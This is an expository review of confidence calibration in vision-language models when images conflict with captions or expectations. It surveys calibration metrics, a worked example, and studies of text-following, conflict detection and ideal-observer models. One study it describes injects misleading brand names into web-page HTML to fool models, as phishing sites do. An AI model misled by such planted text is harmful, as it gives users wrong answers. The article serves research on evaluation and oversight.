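# Confidence calibration in vision-language models when images conflict with text or expectation

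## How models express confidence and how calibration is measured

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, answer questions about medical scans, read documents and operate computers from screenshots. A model can also produce a measure of how likely its answer is to be right, called its confidence. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

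The agreement between confidence and accuracy matters most when sources of evidence conflict. In a modality conflict, an image may support one answer while a caption, a patient's record or the model's own training supports another. If the model's answers get worse in these cases, anyone relying on them would want its confidence to drop too. However, conflict studies mostly record which answer the model chooses. Calibration studies measure how well confidence tracks accuracy, but mostly on ordinary inputs, so figures from the two kinds of study are not interchangeable.

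### From image and prompt to answer

In the most common design, an image encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting network converts these lists into the format the language model uses for tokens, which are words or word fragments. The language model processes the image tokens and the prompt together and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks a token, appends it to the input and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

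Vision-language models differ in how they process images. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) compared eleven open models from eight architectures, including Fuyu-8B, which has no image encoder, and Emu3-Chat, which converts images into tokens from the same vocabulary as its words. Every model still produces a single set of token scores, influenced by the image, the supplied text and associations from training. The output doesn't show which of these raised the score of the highest-scoring token.

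One of their test pictures shows a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder. A model may answer "eagle" or, because pirates in its training data tend to come with parrots, "parrot", and both replies read equally well. To find out what a model favours from training alone, Vankadaru and DuTell ran the same item without the image. They then measured the conflict by the margin

$$m = z_{\text{image}} - z_{\text{prior}},$$

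the logit of the first token of the image's answer minus that of the expected answer. A margin of 2 makes "eagle" about seven times as likely as "parrot", or 88% likely if those are the only two candidates. The margin shows which answer wins and by how much. Whether 88% is the right amount of confidence is a separate question, which takes a record of correct and incorrect answers to settle.

### The inputs at issue

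The text supplied with an image can contradict it. Suppose a user gives a model a photograph of a blue van, with a caption describing it as white, and asks what colour the van in the photograph is. The input contains both answers, but blue is correct because the question is about the photograph.

The image of a pirate with an eagle is a different case because "parrot" appears nowhere in the input. The image conflicts with what the model has learned to expect, so experimenters have to measure that expectation separately, and it varies from model to model. Vankadaru and DuTell counted an item as a conflict for a given model only if the model favored the expected answer when it had no image.

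In other cases the image is missing, degraded or ambiguous, and the evidence is thin rather than contradictory. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, darkened photographs of food to as little as 15% of their original brightness and asked two small models to name the dish. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) tested missing images by replacing them with written descriptions, and found severe overconfidence. If the remaining evidence does not settle the question, the best reply is to abstain, which means declining to answer or reporting that the image is not enough.

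A model's confidence should fall where its accuracy falls, and by about as much. If a model reads the eagle correctly every time, its confidence should not drop on odd pictures just because they are odd.

### Confidence signals and the access they need

Answer probability is the cheapest signal, because the model computes it anyway. For multiple-choice questions, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, take the log-probability $z_k$ of each option's label and normalise over the $K$ options:

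$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}.$$

The confidence is the $p_k$ of the chosen option. For free text, Ferdous averages the probability of each token that the model emitted,

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $x$ is the image and prompt, $y_t$ the $t$-th token and $T$ the length of the answer. Both formulas measure support for a particular wording. Probability can split between "eagle" and "bald eagle" without any doubt about the bird. And in a model that writes out its reasoning first, the final answer may get a probability near 1 merely because the previous sentence already contains it.

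Many users cannot get these token probabilities. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did but Gemini 3.1 Pro does not, and OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-5.4 still do. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, treat GPT-5.4's token scores as unavailable. Both could be right if access depends on the settings used, as a developer's post on OpenAI's community forum, under the heading *GPT-5.1/5.2*, suggests. The developer obtained token probabilities from those two models with reasoning switched off, noting that OpenAI does not support them for reasoning output, but got an empty list whenever they requested a fixed output structure.

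Users can get a model's stated confidence without special access by asking for a number or a phrase. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, therefore consider this method well suited to closed models, although most of the models they tested overstated their confidence. The number depends a good deal on the prompt. Hsiao added a warning about past overconfidence and told the model to argue both sides before deciding, which cut the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 8.9% to 3.8% on a text-only fact-checking task. Some models do not reliably give a number. Ferdous got a readable value from SmolVLM, a model of about two billion parameters, in one of five pilot attempts. When a reply lacked a confidence value, Dang and colleagues entered 50 out of 100, so some of the mild uncertainty in such data may come from the substituted values.

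Agreement across samples is another confidence signal that needs only the model's text output. The experimenter asks the same question several times with some randomness in the token choice and measures the share of replies that match. Variants reword the question or alter the image slightly. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, collected five random samples, three paraphrases and three altered images per item. The method requires repeated runs, a drawback that *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, also notes. A less obvious weakness appears in conflict cases, where a model with a strong enough expectation will answer "parrot" ten times out of ten. Perfect agreement then gives no evidence that the answer is correct.

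A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. Building one requires the model's weights and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. In June 2026 tests by Kumar and colleagues, methods based on internal activations were the most stable family across four open models that click on screenshots. Users of closed models can't see the activations, so they need methods that work from outside the model. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to judge the responses of seven language models from text alone. It ranked a correct response above an incorrect one 86% of the time, but the work did not cover image questions.

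No single confidence signal works best for every model and task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that training on human preferences can worsen the calibration of token probabilities, so asking the model to state its confidence as a number sometimes works better. In a test of judging written summaries, Hsiao found that stated confidence was the more robust signal on the newer GPT models. In image tests by Dang and colleagues, the better signal for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B depended on the benchmark. On ConBench, a general set of image questions, its token probabilities separated right from wrong answers well, while its stated numbers were worse than chance. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of university-level problems, the stated numbers did better. Evidence from open models may not help much in choosing a signal for closed ones. When Kumar and colleagues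 ranked eight methods on both, the average rank correlation between open and closed models was only 0.08.

### Calibration error and its blind spots

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the answer, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No finite test can check this at every value of $p$, so experimenters sort the answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error is the mean gap, weighted by bin size:

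$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of answers. ECE also depends on which answers are counted. Xuan and colleagues use ten bins and, on factual questions, count only those the model attempted, so a model that abstains on its worst cases can get a lower ECE.

An important weakness of ECE is that a model that gives the same confidence every time will look well calibrated wherever its average accuracy happens to match that number. Ferdous found nearly this behavior in Qwen2-VL-2B, whose mean stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 under every condition tested. On clean images, stated confidence and token probability were indistinguishable on the usual plot of accuracy against confidence.

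Discrimination, or AUROC, catches the difference. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

On those clean images, Ferdous measured 0.49 for the stated number, which is chance level, and 0.92 for the token probability. But the model was 99% accurate on about 100 images, so this comparison depends on a single wrong answer. Under strong glare, with about 13 wrong answers, the figures were 0.69 and 0.91.

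The two measures can also rank confidence signals in opposite order. On MMBench, another general set of image questions, Dang and colleagues found that the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a slightly lower ECE than its token probability (0.06 against 0.08) but a much lower AUROC (0.70 against 0.91). Someone who chose the signal with the lower ECE would have picked the one that was worse at finding errors.

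The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2,$$

with $y_i = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, set out how its expected value splits into three parts. Calibration loss is the mismatch between confidence and average accuracy at that confidence. Grouping loss arises when cases with the same confidence have different true chances of being right. The remainder is uncertainty that no forecaster could remove. They illustrate the grouping part with a cancer classifier that assigns a risk of 0.6 to a group in which 60% do have cancer. The classifier is calibrated on that group, and yet one subgroup might consist entirely of cancer patients and another might contain only 20%.

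The last measure concerns decisions. If a system withholds every answer whose confidence is below a threshold, its coverage is the share of questions it still answers, and its risk is the error rate on that share. With $g_i = 1$ for an answer the system releases and 0 for one it withholds,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\sum_i g_i(1-y_i)}{\sum_i g_i}.$$

Raising the confidence threshold for answering usually lowers both the error rate and the share of questions a model answers. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) found that the best models of that time were over 70% accurate on ordinary photographs, but could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions if their error rate was held to 1%. They also point out that temperature scaling, a popular calibration method that rescales all confidences by one constant, does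 not change this trade-off because it keeps answers in the same order of confidence.

They also propose a score for comparing such systems that adds one point for a correct answer, gives zero for an abstention and subtracts $c$ points for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 91% for a penalty of 10.

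### A worked example

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with confidence 0.9. It answers 810 of 900 ordinary inputs correctly, so its accuracy on them matches its confidence. On the other 100 inputs, where the image conflicts with text or expectation, it answers only 30 correctly. Overall accuracy is 84%. Every answer falls in the same confidence bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.90 minus 0.84, or 0.06, which most readers would consider good. On the conflict inputs, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.60.

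The first column of the table describes this model. The second shows the same model after an engineer has lowered every confidence to 0.84, the overall accuracy. The third describes a model that gives the same answers but whose confidence drops to 0.3 on conflicts.

| | 0.90 on everything | 0.84 on everything | 0.90 on ordinary inputs, 0.30 on conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap on conflict inputs | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0 |
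| Brier score | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.102 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Coverage and risk, withholding answers below 0.5 | 100%, 16% | 100%, 16% | 90%, 10% |

The engineer's repair reduces ECE to zero but leaves nearly all of the problem in place. If the questions within each type are equally hard, the first model's Brier score is 0.036 worse than the third's, with only a tenth of that difference due to calibration loss and the rest to grouping loss. ECE understates the problem even more when conflicts are rarer. With 10 conflicts among the 1,000 answers instead of 100, the first model's ECE would be 0.006, but a user who encountered one of the 10 would be no better off.

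Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for this kind of hidden miscalibration in twelve language models on four text benchmarks. They found it in many but not all combinations of model and benchmark, so a low overall ECE is still some evidence, though weak, about calibration on conflict inputs. A straightforward remedy is to report results on conflict inputs separately, which does not require many of them. With 100 conflict answers, the standard error on an accuracy of 30% is under 5 percentage points, far too small to obscure a 60-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

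The missing signal matters more when wrong answers carry a larger penalty. Under the scoring rule of Whitehead and colleagues with a penalty of 1, a model scores 0.68 per question if it answers everything and 0.72 if it withholds the conflict answers. With a penalty of 10, the scores are −0.76 and −0.09. The second score is still negative because ordinary answers are right 90% of the time, and breaking even at that penalty requires about 91%.

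### What makes doubt useful to an overseer

An overseer, the person or system that decides whether to accept, check or reject a model's report, needs the model's confidence to fall when the image conflicts with the text or with expectation. The cleanest test is to ask the same question with agreeing and with conflicting evidence, then compare the fall in confidence with the fall in accuracy. In the worked example, accuracy is 60 points lower with conflicting evidence, but the first model's confidence stays the same.

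Confidence also has to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, including among the conflict cases. The third model in the table would fail this test because it assigns every conflict input a confidence of 0.3, so its AUROC is 0.70 overall but 0.50 within those inputs. An overseer could send all 100 to a specialist but could not tell which 30 answers were correct.

A useful warning identifies which sources of information disagree. A confidence score of 0.4 alone might mean that a scan is too dark to read and should be repeated, or that it contradicts the patient's record and the record should be checked. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, make the related objection that a single score does not distinguish misreading the image from reasoning badly from a correct reading. Their models give separate visual and reasoning scores, which the researchers combine using the harmonic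 mean so that the lower score has more influence. For example, a visual score of 0.3 and a reasoning score of 0.9 yield 0.45.

Giving visual confidence a separate label does not guarantee that the score depends on how the model interpreted the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports experiments that varied the visual part of the written trace preceding the scores. In the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, the distribution of confidence hardly changed in about 64 to 73% of cases, rising to 70 to 79% after training with VL-Calibration. An overseer cannot use a score to locate a visual problem if the score stays the same when the account of the image changes.

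A model's doubt also has to reach the final report. In Ferdous's glare results it did not, because the confidence stated in the reply stayed close to 0.9 even though the token probabilities gave a good warning. A developer with access to the token probability could print it beside the answer, although in the darkest images that signal was not reliably better than chance either. When Vankadaru and DuTell extended their work to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, they ran only the behavioural half of their protocol, without the internal measurements. Users of closed models like these cannot see a warning that stays in the activations, and a warning that reaches the report helps only if a reviewer acts on it.

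## Experiments in which the supplied text contradicts the image

In these experiments, a model receives an image, a question it can answer from the image, and a passage that supports a different answer. If the question is about the image, as with the blue van captioned as white, the answer based on the image is correct. But if the prompt presents the image and the passage as two descriptions of one scene, neither has priority, and the best response is to point out that they disagree. Some experimenters count every text-based answer as an error, while others record only which source the model followed.

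### What false text does to accuracy

Much of the later work responds to *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten models from 2024 on 5,500 questions from four tasks that depend on the image. Three tasks used ordinary photographs, scanned documents and mathematical figures, and the fourth asked which brand a screenshot of a web page showed. Each question appeared with three kinds of text. For the first three tasks, GPT-4o wrote a description that supported the correct answer and a similar one that supported a wrong answer, and the third text was an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. In the brand task, the false text was a misleading brand name injected into the page's HTML, a trick that phishing sites can use to evade detection. The prompt warned the models that the text might be wrong.

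The table gives the accuracy of six of the models in percent, first without any added text and then with the false text.

| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematical figures | Web-page brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 67 → 68 | 87 → 85 | 56 → 49 | 90 → 90 |
| GPT-4o | 78 → 71 | 85 → 74 | 59 → 41 | 89 → 90 |
| Claude Haiku | 50 → 26 | 69 → 40 | 41 → 20 | 84 → 79 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86 → 51 | 91 → 58 | 55 → 29 | 90 → 86 |
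| Molmo-7B-D | 76 → 49 | 74 → 38 | 45 → 33 | 87 → 41 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79 → 29 | 54 → 10 | 36 → 20 | 79 → 55 |

Deng and colleagues call the pattern "blind faith in text". To measure it, they asked each question with the image alone and with the text alone, kept the items on which the two answers differed, and computed a text preference ratio:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{p_{\text{text}}}{p_{\text{text}} + p_{\text{image}}},$$

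where $p_{\text{text}}$ and $p_{\text{image}}$ are the shares of final answers that match the text-only and the image-only answer. On photographs, LLaVA-NeXT-7B had a ratio of 86.3% when the text was right and 85.5% when it was wrong, so "blind" is a fair description. It doesn't fit Claude Sonnet, whose ratio with false text was under 10%.

A model with a low ratio can still have poor accuracy, because the ratio leaves out answers that match neither source. Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio of only 29% with false text on photographs but lost 35 points of accuracy.

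Deng and colleagues measured models' confidence with the image alone and with the text alone, using the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, then sorted the items into three levels of certainty for each source. Models tended to follow the text when text certainty was high and image certainty was low, and the image in the opposite case. When both were low, they often gave an answer that matched neither. The analysis did not cover confidence in the final answer, after the model had received both sources, which is the confidence an overseer would see. The accuracy losses in the table therefore have no matching confidence figures. The analysis also did not count how often models pointed out the contradiction.

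### What changes the pull of the text

Larger models followed false text less, though not by much. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, the text preference ratio on photographs with false text fell from 86% at 7 billion parameters to 74% at 13 billion and 68% at 34 billion. In Phi-3.5, placing the text before the image increased text-following for all three kinds of text. Deng and colleagues suspect this comes from position biases in the underlying language model.

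Telling models to focus on the image had a weak effect. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average ratio from 16.8% to 14.2%. A similar instruction raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with false text from 29% to 34%, still 45 points below its accuracy without the text. Adding such an instruction to a prompt is therefore unlikely to give much protection, at least with open models of that generation.

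Fine-tuning, which here meant further training on 1,000 examples, helped far more. The examples were divided equally between text-only questions, ordinary image questions, and image questions with matching, false and irrelevant text. Accuracy with false text on photographs rose from 29% to 71% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 51% to 83% in Qwen2-VL-7B. Both models then used correct text somewhat less, and Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy with matching descriptions fell from 93% to 87%.

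The benefit transferred unevenly to tasks outside the training set. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's average accuracy over the three text conditions rose from 46% to 72% on web-page brands but only from 41.0% to 41.6% on mathematical figures. The text-only examples were important because without them a model could learn to reject supplied text whether or not it was right. All of these are changes in accuracy. If confidence stayed the same, the tuned models would be better calibrated because they made fewer mistakes, but no one measured that.

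Deng and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Suppose training uses $N$ text-only examples and $M$ examples with images, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ stand for the error that comes from fitting one kind of data with a model shaped by the other. Under their assumptions, the upper bound on the expected loss contains the term

$$\frac{M}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}} \quad \text{for text-only inputs and} \quad \frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}} \quad \text{for inputs with images.}$$

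Language models learn from far more text than images, so $N$ is much larger than $M$ and the second term is larger. This makes a preference for text plausible, but a looser upper bound does not prove a larger error. The looser bound alone also cannot explain why some models built on language models favour the image.

### How the favoured source varies with the task

Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025), in *Mixed Signals*, built five datasets containing a total of 1,729 pairs of images and contradictory text. The tasks were to decide whether two nodes of a graph are connected, decide whether a function is convex, find the roots of a polynomial, choose the right answer to a science question, and judge whether a statement about spatial relations is true. The researchers altered the text by rule or by hand, for instance by changing one root of a polynomial without changing its plot. They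 tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.2-90B and two sizes of Qwen2-VL.

Their bias score is the percentage of answers that follow the image minus the percentage that follow the text. It ranged from +56.8 for GPT-4o mini on polynomial roots to −74.4 for Qwen2-VL-72B on spatial statements. Even a single model could go either way. For GPT-4o, the scores can be set beside its accuracy with each source alone:

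| Task | Accuracy, text alone | Accuracy, image alone | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph connectivity | 92.9% | 96.0% | +52.3 |
| Convexity | 94.1% | 92.5% | −65.2 |
| Polynomial roots | 34.7% | 98.8% | +42.3 |
| Science questions | 92.9% | 84.8% | +19.1 |
| Spatial statements | 98.8% | 67.7% | +6.9 |

A model's average ability with each source is a poor guide to which one it will follow when they conflict. When asked about roots, GPT-4o mostly followed the plot, understandably, since the plot marks them in red while the formula has to be solved. But it handled convexity about equally well from either source and still followed the formula far more often. On spatial statements, it was 31 points more accurate with text, yet it leaned slightly towards the image.

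Difficulty within a task explains part of the variation. On small graphs, models tended to follow the written adjacency matrix, a table of which nodes are joined, but on graphs with 32 or more edges most relied exclusively on the picture. With polynomials, they followed the formula at degree 1 and moved towards the plot from degree 2 upwards. The pattern was less clear in other tasks. Harder science questions mostly produced more wrong answers, and the Qwen models showed no consistent shift on convexity, where difficulty was measured only by the formula's length.

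Pezeshkpour and colleagues did not measure confidence, but they asked each model which source would be easier to use. The stronger models named the source they had followed. The researchers also mention that a few models sometimes listed both sets of roots for degree-1 polynomials without being prompted, but do not say how often.

### Uncertainty about each source alone

*When Modalities Conflict* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the difficulty of each item for each of six open models from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families. A typical item pairs a picture of a red square with a question about its colour. The experimenters can make the image harder by shrinking the square, covering part of it or adding other shapes. They can make the text harder by replacing "The square is blue" with a sentence saying that the square is the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings.

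The procedure begins with two separate runs, one with the question and the image and one with the question and the text. In each run, the researchers compute the entropy of the probabilities for the answer token,

$$H = -\sum_{y} p(y)\log p(y),$$

where $y$ ranges over the vocabulary. Entropy is near 0 if the model puts almost all its probability on "red", and about 0.69 (with natural logarithms) if it divides it equally between "red" and "orange". The researchers then combine the text-only entropy $H^{(t)}$ and the image-only entropy $H^{(v)}$ into a relative uncertainty:

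$$\Delta H_{\text{rel}} = \frac{2\,(H^{(t)} - H^{(v)})}{H^{(t)} + H^{(v)}}.$$

The scale runs from −2 to 2, and negative values mean that the model is more certain with the text than with the image. For example, entropies of 0.2 for the text and 0.6 for the image give −1.

A third run supplied both sources and recorded which one the model followed. In all six models, the share of text-based answers fell steadily as $\Delta H_{\text{rel}}$ rose. The curves had similar shapes but different positions. Zhang and colleagues call the value at which a model follows each source half the time its balance point, and interpret it as the model's built-in preference. The Qwen models had negative balance points, meaning that the text had to be clearly easier than the image before they followed it half the time. The LLaVA models had balance points near or above zero.

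Separating ability from preference changes some comparisons between models. Qwen2.5-VL had a stronger preference for images than Qwen2-VL. Its balance point was more negative, meaning that it continued to follow the image when the text was considerably easier. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often overall, but it was also better at reading these particular pictures, so the image was easier than the text in more of its items.

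The formula discards the overall level of uncertainty. Entropies of 0.01 and 0.03 also give −1, although the model is nearly certain with either source. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues split the items at the median total entropy. The decline appeared in both halves, with balance points somewhat closer to zero among the more uncertain items.

The researchers also used a technique called the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer of a model into token scores, as if the model had to answer at that layer. They counted how often the leading answer switched between the image's and the text's across layers. Within 0.5 of the balance point, LLaVA-1.6-7B switched 1.43 times per item on average, compared with 0.71 times farther away. Switching was rare when the sentence described a different object ("The triangle is blue"), so the contradiction itself seems to cause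 it.

Later work also finds a difference between the two families. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* reports that on CLEVR-CONFLICT, a set of simple rendered objects, LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image 9.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 80.7%. LLaVA's answer settled in the middle layers, while Qwen's flipped sharply in the late ones. *Beyond Fixed Biases*, the 2026 conference version of the work by Zhang and colleagues, reports that fine-tuning on items where one source is much easier did not generalise, but fine-tuning on items near the balance point changed the preference robustly and reduced the switching. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) likewise attributes much of the apparent preference for text to stronger textual evidence.

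Zhang and colleagues used entropy, a confidence signal, to predict whether a model would follow the image or the text. They did not test whether confidence in the final answer matched accuracy, or count replies that mentioned the contradiction. Their result still suggests that models may be overconfident when the text is a short, direct, false sentence, because such sentences produce low text entropy and models follow low-entropy text most. If a model's confidence in its final answer mainly reflects how clear the source it followed was, that confidence will be high when it follows such a sentence. Recording the entropy of the third run and marking the answers right or wrong would test this.

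### Reporting one source while the other contradicts it

In the experiments so far, a model that follows the text may have misjudged which source the question was about. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, removed that doubt by specifying the source in each question. For example, they paired a photograph of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and asked either what was in the image or what the caption said. They tested four open models of 7 billion parameters, using pictures from five standard image collections.

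When the image and caption conflicted, accuracy was lower than with the requested source alone for almost every model and dataset, and most errors named the object in the other source. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked for the caption than when asked for the image, even though the caption was a short sentence in their input. Qwen2.5-VL's losses were mostly similar for the two sources, but it did poorly at reporting the image on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are very small.

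The researchers then used probes to find out what information the models had. One pair of probes recovered the image's label and the caption's label from the activations, with high accuracy after the early layers. Another kind of probe predicted whether the image and caption agreed, and on the Pascal VOC collection its accuracy approached 100% in the final layers of all four models. The mismatches were often blatant, such as a picture of a car captioned as a horse, so subtler conflicts could be harder to detect. But on these items, the models failed to use information that their activations contained.

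The way the activations grouped did predict the errors. Hua and colleagues sorted them into clusters, which sometimes followed the image labels and sometimes the captions. The more the clusters favoured the requested source over the other, the more accurate the answers were, with a correlation of 0.94 across models, collections and instructions. They also found individual attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the input, that promoted whichever source the prompt asked for. Multiplying the output of one such head in Qwen2.5-VL by ten improved accuracy on nearly all the collections.

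This study did not measure the models' confidence or whether they mentioned the mismatch. A probe that detects disagreement could give an overseer the warning they need about conflicting sources, if a developer built it into the system. It is not in itself a confidence signal, because a model can report the requested source correctly despite the conflict.

### Whether models report the disagreement

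How often models report a conflict depends heavily on whether the prompt invites them to. *CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) changed one object or attribute in the captions of everyday photographs and asked about the changed detail. One of the four possible answers was "Conflicting information – cannot answer", which was correct for all 1,289 conflicting pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 88% of the time, GPT-5 87%, the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini 14%, and Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model from 2025, 4%. Without answer options, the models reported the conflict 92%, 81%, 40% and 20% of the time, respectively.

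Popordanoska and colleagues describe this as spontaneous detection, but their prompts tell the model to report any contradiction between the image and the description, so the scores show what models can do on request. The scores also need to be checked for false alarms. InstructBLIP detected 64% of the conflicts, the best result among the open models, but answered only 43% of questions correctly when the caption was accurate. This comparison covers only open models, so the false-alarm rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are unknown. Conflicts about position, such as left and right, were harder to detect, and GPT-5 caught 68% of them.

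In the *Mixed Signals* experiments, Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tried prompts that told models to answer "Mismatch" when the text and image conflicted, on sets in which half the pairs matched. With the simplest such prompt, GPT-4o classified 68% to 87% of pairs correctly, depending on the task. Qwen2-VL-72B was close to the 50% expected by chance on the three mathematical tasks. *GAVEL* (2026) instead gives the model a pair known to be inconsistent and asks it to explain the error and locate it in the image. This tests the quality of the explanation, not whether the model would have raised the problem.

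The clearest test of whether models report conflicts unprompted is in *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* (Wu, Kale and Raghunathan, 2025). The standard prompt introduced the image and the text as descriptions of a scene and asked a question without hinting at a conflict. GPT-4o then judged whether each reply indicated one. The models tested on images were GPT-4o, LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian. The researchers also presented the same disagreements as two texts or as two images. Models reported up to about 90% of conflicts within a single modality, but as few as 3% of those between an image and a text.

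Weak vision cannot explain the gap, because the models reported conflicts between two images about as often as conflicts between two texts. Explicitly asking the models to report conflicts raised the rates but did not close the gap. Wu and colleagues trace part of it to attention, the mechanism that weights different parts of the input. In LLaVA-NeXT, the text contributed more than the image, and increasing the weight on the image improved detection by up to 18 percentage points, though that test asked about the conflict directly.

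*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a broader range of hidden flaws on 654 tasks, including instructions that mention an object missing from the picture and web pages whose contents contradict each other. The missing-object tasks are closer to a conflict between image and supplied text, since the web-page contradictions lie within one image. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, pointed out the missing object in 28% of those cases and GPT-4o in 44%. When asked directly whether the object was present, o3 answered correctly 96% of the time and GPT-4o 90%. Across all four kinds of flaw, direct questions raised o3's score from 31% to 83% and GPT-4o's from 35% to 65%.

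The scores on direct questions may partly reflect a bias toward answering "yes" or "no", because the correct answer appears to be the same for every item of a given kind. InternVL2.5-8B scored 92% on missing objects, where "no" was correct, and 3% on contradictions, where "yes" was correct. This caveat does not apply to the low unprompted rates.

Yan and colleagues also asked models to write out their reasoning before answering, and scored the reasoning and answer separately. GPT-4o's reasoning identified the flaw in 41% of cases, but its final answer did so in only 18%. On contradictory web pages, the gap was 38 percentage points for GPT-4o and 35 for o3. A user who sees only the answer would miss these warnings. Requiring the model to ask a clarifying question revealed the flaw in more than 94% of cases for both models. However, every task in the set was flawed, so the result does not show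 how often this requirement would lead to needless questions about ordinary requests.

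## How an ideal observer would weigh conflicting evidence

To judge how confident a model should be when an image and text conflict, researchers have borrowed a standard from the study of human perception called the ideal observer, a hypothetical reasoner that weighs every piece of evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes. They need such a standard because counting how often a model follows false text does not show how confident it should have been. For example, a clear caption may be better evidence than the badly blurred photograph beside it, and a model that follows the caption with moderate confidence is behaving sensibly.

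### The precedent in human perception

Ernst and Banks (2002) asked four people to judge the height of a bar that they could see, feel between finger and thumb, or both. The bar was 55 mm high on average, and in some trials it looked up to 6 mm taller or shorter than it felt. If sight and touch each give an estimate with independent random error, the most precise combination is a weighted average in which the weight on sight is

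$$w_V = \frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2 + 1/\sigma_H^2},$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_H^2$ are the variances of the errors by sight and by touch. Touch gets the remaining weight.

The researchers estimated both variances from trials with one sense alone, then made the visual display noisier in steps. The smallest height difference people could reliably detect by sight rose from about 4% of the bar's height to 20%, compared with 8.5% by touch. Given those thresholds, the weight on sight should fall from about 0.82 to 0.15, and people's judgements using both senses came close to the predictions. On this account, vision dominates touch, as earlier psychologists had often described, when it is the more precise of the two.

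The variance of the combined estimate is $\sigma_V^2\sigma_H^2/(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_H^2)$, which is smaller than either variance and does not depend on how far apart the two estimates are. This observer therefore becomes more certain with a second source even if the sources disagree. That is harmless when discrepancies are small, and none of the four participants noticed any. Ernst and Banks point out that people might discount one sense if the discrepancy were much larger. A photograph of a dog captioned as a cat is one of these larger discrepancies.

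### The rule for two competing answers

For a choice between two answers, it is easier to work in log-odds, the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, define a model's preference as

$$s_J = \log \frac{P(a_T \mid t, v)}{P(a_V \mid t, v)},$$

where $t$ is the text, $v$ the image, and $a_T$ and $a_V$ the answers they support. The question is part of every input, so the notation omits it. A preference of 0 means 50% for each answer, +1 means 73% for the text's answer and +3 means 95%. Negative values favour the image's answer.

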